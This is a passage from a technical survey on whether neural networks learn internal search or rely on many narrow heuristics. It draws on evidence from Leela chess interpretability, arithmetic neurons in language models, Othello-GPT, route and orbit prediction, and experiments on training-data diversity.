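From about four million Lichess puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each first move had to lead to its own predictable reply and follow-up, and the two lines had to use different landing squares. Cruz then replaced activations on the squares of one line to see how this affected the other. Replacing those on the third-move square of line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa.

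Some of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities add up to 1, so making B less likely must make other moves more likely. But the experiment also shows that B's later move affects the choice even when A is a serious competitor. The consequences of two lines therefore seem to affect the network's choice in the same run, which is a small step towards search. The result doesn't show the network generating new lines when the first ones fail, as the DRC does when a route is blocked. The groups of puzzles were also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups for which Cruz gives counts.

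A newer Leela network provides further evidence of parallel computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) approximated each layer with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers switched features off one at a time to find the hundred that most affected each of the network's top two moves. The overlap between the two sets (shared features divided by all features in either set) averaged 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features out of each hundred. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63 per cent. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move.

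The two moves have largely separate pathways. The network's design encourages this separation, because the network scores each move from the activations at that move's two squares. The overlap rose to 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square, as expected if the design contributes to the separation. Separate pathways would also appear in a network that matched each move against its own stored patterns and never represented a reply, so the low overlap is stronger evidence for parallel evaluation than for search.

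### Patterns that span several moves

A chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong as p.b. instead attributes the look-ahead results to learned tactical patterns that happen to span several moves. On this account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns when the move fails, for instance if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

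A network that recognized this pattern would need information about h4 too. Damaging the activations there would spoil its answer, and a probe could read the rook's destination. Patching and probing therefore can't separate the two explanations by themselves, but testing the network on combinations it has never seen can. A network that calculates could combine what it learned about bishop moves and blocked checks in a new position, while one that matches patterns would need examples of that particular exception.

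In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and tend to have surprising solutions. From 193,704 problems, p.b. kept 1,895 with normal rules and exactly one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves. If a network finds mates by calculation, p.b. argued, it should do worse on longer ones and should evaluate the position as winning once it has found a mate.

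Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its results didn't match either prediction. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30 per cent for those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to about zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move. The network seems to have judged those positions by counting material, although calculating the mate should have shown that White was winning.

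One of the paper's authors replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may have found many first moves because they looked natural, without working out why they won, so its win estimate would stay low. The original puzzles were filtered with the small network to remove such lucky guesses. The critic objected that filtering with a weaker model would invite the opposite complaint, that the remaining puzzles had been selected to be hard for this kind of network.

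The depth test is also weaker evidence than it appears. In the critic's own view, short mates probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to show an idea. If so, longer problems could be both easier to guess and harder to calculate. The win estimates are stronger evidence, since a network that had found a forced mate should predict a win.

The conference version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues repeats the interventions on the value output. In their puzzles, damaging the third move's landing square lowered the estimated chance of winning as well as the probability of the correct move. Removing the output of L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. The value output therefore uses information about future moves, at least in positions like those in the puzzles. Both findings can be true if Leela's look-ahead works on the short, common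 tactics of real games but rarely reaches the end of a composed problem.

The critic and the author ended up fairly close. The critic accepted that the results were compatible with Leela relying mostly on patterns, with occasional help from look-ahead, but still ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its strength. The author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength, and expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns. They disagreed more about whether there is a sharp boundary between recognizing patterns and looking ahead. A rule for one arrangement of pieces can generalize to its mirror image, then to other columns, then to any rook mate that a bishop can block, and the author saw no point on this scale where recognition turns into look-ahead. The critic considered calculation a different activity,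 in which a player moves the pieces mentally and examines the resulting position.

### Solutions that disappear

Leela doesn't always play the solutions it finds, whatever produces them. Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and finishing the run. In a tournament between these truncated networks, playing strength rose unevenly with depth. The version that stopped after layer 5 was rated 993. Five more layers raised the rating only to 1,082, but the last four raised it to 2,268.

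In other puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move while the full network chose a wrong one. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles where the full network gave each of the solver's later moves more than 50 per cent probability once the earlier moves had been played, so it could complete the solution if someone else started it. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

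The signs of look-ahead were still present in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of cases, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero did more damage than removing the other 4,095. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing that weight reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead therefore still favoured the solution, but other contributions outweighed it. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final attention step and lost that position only in the last computation before the output.

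Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network preferred safe moves, such as those that keep its king well protected. They used the evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own side.

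To test whether this preference caused the errors, they steered the activations in layer 13, the second-to-last layer, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

The steering result fits the explanation well, but it doesn't prove that every recovered solution came from look-ahead. On the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A network that becomes more aggressive will find more sacrifices, and sacrifices are the right move far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. Some middle layers may likewise have chosen the right move only because they favour checks and captures. Cutting the weight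 in L12H12 gives better evidence that look-ahead contributed. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in layer 13, the cut removed it from first place in 29.9 per cent. In the rest, the move had enough support from elsewhere, which could be other look-ahead mechanisms or plain heuristics.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. When they removed White's g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. They attribute the low initial probability to features that overvalued White's defences. The network had detected the attack, since activating a feature that marked h7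 as protected by Black's rook lowered the probability of the mating move to about 9 per cent.

Look-ahead and heuristics in such a network both add to the scores of moves, and the network plays the move with the highest total. Look-ahead can therefore be present in the activations without determining the move, so a wrong move doesn't show that look-ahead was missing. This makes Leela's failures on composed problems weaker evidence that it lacks look-ahead, because that test used only the network's outputs. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela looks ahead but doesn't plan, because the look-ahead doesn't decide its move.

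### How much the training signal explains

To test whether Leela was trained to prefer the safe moves in the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of cases. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favoured the correct move. They probably never occurred, and the network applied a preference for safe moves that is usually right. In solved puzzles, the final layer made the full engine's search more efficient.

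Leela's search can correct the network's recurring mistakes because it evaluates moves the network rates poorly. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from sampled solutions has no such correction, so learning from search favors look-ahead in a way that learning from reward often does not.

Like Leela, a transformer developed at DeepMind learned chess from an engine's calculations. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, reported that this network, trained on Stockfish's evaluations, could play very strong chess without external search. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questions the "grandmaster-level" description. The network's results against people differed from its results against other chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues gave one possible reason: the network makes occasional tactical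 mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. Jenner and colleagues think the DeepMind network may also look ahead internally, because they consider it similar to their Leela network in strength and design.

Unfamiliar versions of chess better show how far such skill extends. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained only to copy moves. It followed the rules in positions very different from its training data, and often chose sensible moves. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the starting back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a large number of pawns. Programs that search handled these variants better. Against human players on Lichess, however, the network was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess. Its ability to follow the rules evidently carries over more easily than its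 strategy, and that ability could come from general mechanisms like Leela's rook heads without any look-ahead.

Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate people, takes a skill rating as an input and predicts the move a player of that rating would make. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the attention heads that mattered lay on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper at the higher rating, in a network of eight layers. But using deeper layers is a poor measure of looking further ahead, because the shift was not measurably larger for longer mates, which require more calculation. The extra shift relative to another good move in the same position was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates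 in three, with overlapping margins of error.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of learning from search, because the networks differ in design and data as well as in what they learned to predict. The critic of learned search proposed an experiment that controls the training data. A network would learn both to choose moves and to detect forced mates. The researchers would remove one tactical pattern from the mate examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still play through the pattern internally and recognize the mate, while one that relies on stored patterns would miss it. Jenner expected a very narrow pattern to carry over to mate detection either way, because the two outputs share most of the network, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-row mates.

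## Skilled networks that run on many narrow rules

Chess networks seem to get much of their strength from stored patterns, but nobody has listed those patterns and shown how they combine. Researchers have come closer with simpler tasks, such as short sums and legal moves in Othello, where the correct answer is always known.

### Small sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer arithmetic problems like 226 − 68 in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. They used only numbers that the models treat as single tokens. For Llama-3 8B, their main model, that meant numbers up to 1,000.

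Besides attention, every layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is an activation computed from the other activations at the same token. When its value is high, it adds a fixed list of numbers to those activations, which can raise the scores of some possible next tokens. In Llama-3 8B, neurons in the first layer add information about each number in the arithmetic problem, such as whether it exceeds 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) are enough to produce the answer.

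Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, suppose the range neuron is active along with two invented neurons, one for answers ending in 8 and one for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each neuron adds one point to the score of every number that fits its pattern.

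| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No other number gets three points. A one-point lead makes 158 only about 2.7 (*e*) times as probable as 168. With ten neurons of each kind, the lead is ten points and the ratio becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Many rules that are each weak and ambiguous can therefore combine to give a confident answer.

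Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. When they deleted all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. Deleting neurons for several of a sum's patterns at once reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The sums that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. On the sums it got wrong, the matching neurons added slightly less to the correct answer.

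Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign that they had. The rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they gradually settled into their final form. By contrast, small networks trained on a single arithmetic task can switch abruptly from memorized answers to a general method.

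*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) later found a more orderly procedure in two of the same models and a close relative of Llama-3 8B. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle for 10, the number 27 lies seven tenths of the way round and 15 lies five tenths. Adding the two gives twelve tenths, the same position as two tenths, so the answer ends in 2.

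Researchers tested this in GPT-J by running a sum with the wrong first number and inserting an idealized version of the right number, built only from the line and the circles. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, while inserting the complete original activations raised it by 8.34. The idealized version worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, where a standard statistical summary of the activations did better.

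The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one remainder after division by 5 could be responding to one stretch of the circle for 5. Based on a small exploratory analysis, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Modular Arithmetic* that a remainder neuron may be tracking the units digit, and a range neuron the higher digits. At least for addition, neurons that look like a bag of heuristics when examined one at a time may together perform a fairly systematic calculation.

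The rules are also less narrow than they first appeared. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears in symbols, Python code or words. Llama-3 8B got 75.4 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 96.9 per cent in code and 65.3 per cent in words. When it solved an addition or subtraction in code or words but failed in symbols, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures. The answer can already be read from many of the layers they copied from, so the copying may partly have carried over a finished answer. All these experiments used numbers that fit in one token, so it is unclear whether the method extends to longer numbers.

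### A board built from local rules

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of random legal moves. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. Linear probes can recover from its activations whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours", and changing that representation makes the network predict moves that are legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board representations in seven language models that they trained on the game.

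jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that Othello-GPT most likely works out the board by combining many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. A person would replay the game move by move and turn over the captured discs, but that takes up to 60 successive updates, and the network has only eight layers.

One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Another neuron switches the first one off when B4 is empty. This rule is a good guess, because a disc on the edge often captures a line running inwards, but it also applies in some positions where B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. Later layers correct these mistakes. The rule is limited to this part of the board, and the network doesn't apply it even one row down.

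Other neurons use the board to find legal moves. The game has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. The researchers found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that identified 75.2 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. But deleting such neurons usually lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5 per cent. The researchers also said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

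Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the idea more systematically. They fitted each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The network stayed accurate when these neurons were replaced with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they were deleted. The researchers also deleted the neurons for one pattern at a time, each pattern being one that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 7.9 per cent where a different pattern did. The rules matter, but in most positions where the deleted pattern applied, something else kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues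 also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that track captures across the whole board, which don't fit a description in terms of local rules.

A commenter on the 2024 post argued that the network's architecture may force it to rely on rules of thumb. A general component for turning over discs would need the state of the board before the current move. The network computes that state at the previous token, but only in its later layers, and a transformer can't feed those results back into its earlier layers at the next token. It has to work with partial results that are probably right, and rules of thumb suit that well. One of the researchers agreed that the network could be close to the best solution for its design. If so, its rules are better evidence about transformers with few layers than about any general tendency of training to prefer heuristics.

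### Routes that fail after a detour

Narrow rules should fail where their conditions no longer hold. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if distances were slightly different, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, the first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. All three nearly always chose a turn that existed, and probes could identify the current intersection with at least 91 per cent accuracy.

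Choosing legal next moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a column is legal until it is full. A program that ignores the board and treats every column as legal is right in more than 99 per cent of positions. Telling two positions apart requires comparing longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same place with the same destination, and whether it correctly distinguishes the continuations when the places or destinations differ. They also forced random detours on the networks, always leaving a way to the destination.

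| Training routes | Same place recognized (1 is perfect) | Different places told apart (1 is perfect) | Routes completed, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour usually made the first network fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of such routes would contain none, which is close to the 69 per cent that the network completed.

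After a detour, the network is at an ordinary intersection with the same destination as before, and only the sequence of turns that led there is unusual. A network that worked out its position and then found a route from it should still be able to reach the destination, so this one must have relied heavily on familiar sequences of turns.

The scores for recognizing places are harder to interpret because, unlike the detour results, they depend on a threshold. A turn counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, but a network trained on shortest routes may give a legal turn less than that because the turn is wasteful. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such sensitive thresholds.

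The network trained on random walks was larger than the first and had about thirty times as many training routes. Size and quantity alone don't explain its success, because the network trained on altered distances was just as large, had ten times as many training routes as the first, and did worse. Random walks also include the odd turns that shortest routes leave out. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games recognized equivalent positions and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games did neither.

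A bag of heuristics can be robust if training has covered enough of the situations where its rules must work. Othello-GPT learned from random games and seems to run largely on local rules, yet networks trained this way behave coherently when someone interferes with the game.

### Orbits without gravity

Another test is to give a trained network a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions and got a different, meaningless one for each of five samples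 of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Researchers trained Othello networks further on small sets of arbitrary labels, with identical boards always getting the same label, and checked how the networks labelled new games. A transformer that had learned to predict moves was no better at treating identical boards alike than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). It tended to give the same label to different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Another network, trained to write out the whole board, often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. These networks apparently kept the parts of the board they needed for their predictions.

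Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. The 2025 study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as an unrelated token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make the predictions stable. Given a long history of positions, their transformers fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it. When the researchers limited the network to the most recent positions, it represented gravitational forces.

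A network that predicts such orbits with an ellipse is using a general rule, even if it doesn't represent force. Failing a test for Newton's law therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on a bag of heuristics. The different formulas for different samples are better evidence of heuristics, but the network that produced them had also learned a poor map of space. Transformers can learn to predict these orbits from either ellipses or forces, depending on how much of the past they can use.

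### Why narrow rules were enough

None of these tasks requires a network to compare possible futures. A sum has one answer, a legal move in Othello need not be a good one, and predicting a planet's motion involves no choices. Finding a short route normally does require comparison, but a conventional algorithm had already done that to produce the training routes, so the network only had to reproduce the next turn.

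The calculations are also short. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on a few lines of at most eight squares, and the sums in these experiments have two numbers of up to three digits each.

Training also covered the test cases densely. Othello has an enormous number of positions, but the same 1,036 patterns recur in all of them. Manhattan has about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination, and the shortest training routes contain about 110 million turns, an average of about five per combination. Vafa and colleagues kept the test pairs of start and destination out of the training set, but a test pair could still occur partway through a longer training route. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues favours tuned rules over search under these conditions.

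Sokoban, with its permanent mistakes and no solved examples for the DRC to imitate, is less favourable to narrow rules.

### When a set of rules is an algorithm

A set of rules that gives the right answer for every input computes the same function as an algorithm, so it can be unclear what distinguishes the two. A commenter on the Othello work suggested a criterion from complexity theory. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so handling every size requires a family of circuits, and the family counts as an algorithm only if a single program can generate all of them. Othello's 1,036 patterns meet a version of this criterion, because one short rule about enclosing discs generates every pattern on a board of any size. However, the network seems to have learned its rules separately for different parts of the board, and nothing in it could generate the rules for a larger board.

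One way to tell whether a network has learned an algorithm or a set of narrow rules is to test it on larger problems. An algorithm should handle them if it gets more steps, as the DRC with strengthened weights did in Sokoban. Rules for particular squares or ranges of numbers don't cover them.

Leaving cases out of training can also test whether a network relies on narrow rules. Li and colleagues withheld every Othello game that began with one opening, a quarter of all possible games, and their network still predicted legal moves in them. It couldn't have memorized those games, but it could still have used narrow rules, because the local patterns in the missing games also occur in the others. A sharper experiment would remove every game in which a diagonal makes a move to one chosen corner legal, but keep games in which the equivalent diagonals do so for other corners. The network should still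 predict the missing move if it uses one procedure for all squares, but not if it uses separate rules.

Deleting part of a shared procedure should cause related errors on nearly all problems, while deleting a narrow rule should affect only the cases it covers. The results of the arithmetic and Othello deletions mostly fit what we would expect from narrow rules, but both also somewhat reduced performance on other cases, as one would expect if rules share parts.

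On present evidence, a bag of heuristics can be enough for very high performance on a task whose local patterns are limited and well covered by training. It is still disputed whether heuristics could be enough for general competence. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that they can generalize fully even in arithmetic, and suggest that better results may require fundamental changes in training and architecture. The transfer between symbols, code and words is evidence for heuristics, because it shows that rules learned in one form of a problem can work in others. But in the Manhattan routes, a network with almost perfect scores failed after one unfamiliar turn, which is evidence against them.

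In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a single network can contain both general mechanisms and heuristics and use whichever predicts best. They point out that Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules are enough once few squares remain empty.

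## Experiments that vary the diversity of training data

The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts that more varied training should favour search. One way to test this is to train the same kind of network on more or fewer distinct problems and compare what it learns. Several groups have done this, though mostly with tasks much simpler than Sokoban.

### Fewer Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues trained DRC agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels and tested them all on the same new levels. An agent with only 1,000 levels plays each one many times, so it has many chances to memorize solutions. The researchers compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has about 300,000 fewer weights and does about a third of the computation.

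After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network, DRC(3,3), had the smaller gap even though it had more room to memorize. The pattern was very similar in Boxworld, with training sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels. In this game, the agent uses coloured keys to open matching boxes. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make a level unsolvable.

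Agents trained on 1,000 Sokoban levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels than agents trained on larger sets did. If the agents were simply memorizing, the smallest set should have been the easiest to master. Guez and colleagues attribute the result to exploration, because an agent can only memorize a solution it has already found, and a larger set offers a more gradual path from easy levels to hard ones. When they trained the networks to imitate an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore, both network sizes made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels.

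These results suggest that extra computation helps a network learn something that transfers to new levels, but they don't show what it learns. Guez and colleagues did not look inside their agents, and a good rule for avoiding dead ends would also transfer. The later studies that found plans inside DRC agents used the usual large training set, so they don't establish whether an agent trained on 1,000 levels also forms plans.

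### Layouts, objects and recipes

Some levels differ only in where the walls are, but counting levels treats them all as equally new. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of variety in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using a grid game called Banyan. The agent has to make a goal object by transforming objects or putting them next to each other, following a recipe up to six levels deep. It sees the whole grid and a description of the goal object, but not the recipe. Combining the wrong objects can end the attempt.

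A Banyan task has a layout that determines the walls and starting positions, a topology that gives the abstract shape of the recipe, and an object assignment that fills that shape with particular objects. The researchers trained agents on a collection of tasks with few or many variants of one component, then continued training on a new collection with 10,000 new layouts or object assignments, or 256 new topologies. They measured the transfer gap, which is the success rate at the start of the new collection minus the rate at the end of the old one.

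The gap shrank towards zero as any of the three components became more varied. A gap of zero can also mean that an agent does equally badly on both collections, so the success rates matter too. More topologies in the first collection also clearly improved how well agents did on that collection after training on the second, while more layouts or objects had no visible effect of this kind. An agent that knows the right order of steps for one topology can reuse that order with any layout or set of objects, but every new topology needs its own order. The difference fits the argument that the *N* in Hubinger and colleagues' model should count the different policies a task requires, and that thousands of new layouts may add little to *N*.

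Agents that trained on ten collections in a row improved less from one collection to the next when each collection was too varied. With 16 layouts and 16 topologies per collection, the success rate at the end of each collection rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth, although these agents improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first collection without seeing it again. Seth and colleagues suggest that training was refining what all the tasks share and that this limited learning of what was specific to each new collection. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau, and the same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game.

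High diversity therefore seems to favour shared procedures over specialized ones, even when some specialization would help. The shared procedures may not involve planning, though. The rules for combining objects never change in Banyan, so an agent could do well by remembering which objects go together. Seth and colleagues did not probe for plans, but they checked how well some of their agents predicted future reward at the switch between collections, and found smaller errors after more diverse training.

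### Memorized tasks and a general formula

Researchers can see much more precisely when small transformers shift from memorization to a more general solution, because they can calculate what a perfect memorizer would answer. The experiments use in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) established the basic result in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each input to their transformer contained up to 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of eight numbers and *y = w·x* plus noise. The hidden list *w* is the task, and the network had to predict each *y* from its *x* and the pairs before it. During training, *w* came from a fixed set of *M* tasks, while the *x* values and the noise were new every time. The network could therefore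 memorize the tasks but not whole inputs.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor stores all *M* tasks and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where *E* is that task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general predictor, ridge regression, has no stored tasks and calculates

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

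from the examples, where *X* holds their inputs, *y* holds their outputs and *I* is the identity matrix.

An example with a single number in place of each list shows the difference. Suppose σ² is 0.25 and training contained only two tasks, y = x and y = −x. The predictor is given the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 and must predict the output for input 3.

| Task | Examples | Correct answer | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
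|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x (in training) | 1→1, 2→2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| y = 2x (new) | 1→2, 2→4 | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

The memorizing predictor does slightly better on the stored task and much worse on the new one. Since training contains only stored tasks, no predictor can achieve a lower average training loss than the memorizing one.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training moved the network towards memorization, while above it, more training moved the network towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have reduced the training loss further.

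The threshold was roughly proportional to the number of values in *w*: about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 values. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number, so the training tasks did not need to cover the space densely. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made performance worse.

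Greater capacity encouraged memorization in this task, whereas the larger DRC generalized better in Sokoban. One possible reason is that even the small transformer could carry out ridge regression, so extra capacity mostly added room to store tasks. In Sokoban, extra layers also provide more steps of computation, which a general procedure may need.

### Whether the threshold is permanent

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that more diverse training can delay memorization for a very long time without ruling it out. They studied transformers on regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn based on earlier draws. In all three tasks, the transformers mostly behaved like a memorizing predictor, a general one or a mixture of the two.

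On their account, training weighs how well each predictor fits the data against how complicated it is. The general predictor has the same length however many tasks there are, while the memorizing one has to store every task. This is the same comparison as the one between a pathfinding program and a list of turns, except that training here also rewards the memorizer for its better fit. If *t* is the number of training steps and *D* the number of tasks, the log odds in favour of memorization are

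γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − C(D).

ΔL(D) is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss, and C(D) is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up during training. At the start, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. It switches to memorization when the two terms are equal, at

t* = [C(D) / (γ·ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5. If the penalty C is 100 and the advantage ΔL is 0.1, the switch comes at (100/0.1)², or one million steps. Suppose also that doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty to 200, and halves the advantage to 0.05 because a denser set of stored tasks approximates the general predictor more closely. The switch then comes at 16 million steps. Researchers who stopped both runs at ten million steps would find that the first network memorized and the second generalized, and could easily conclude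 that a threshold number of tasks lay between them.

After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the transformers' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 is perfect). In the urn task, they found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorization. They present this as evidence against Raventós and colleagues' claim that such networks only move closer to the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller network for four times as long and found the same threshold, but in the example above, the switch moved by a factor of sixteen.

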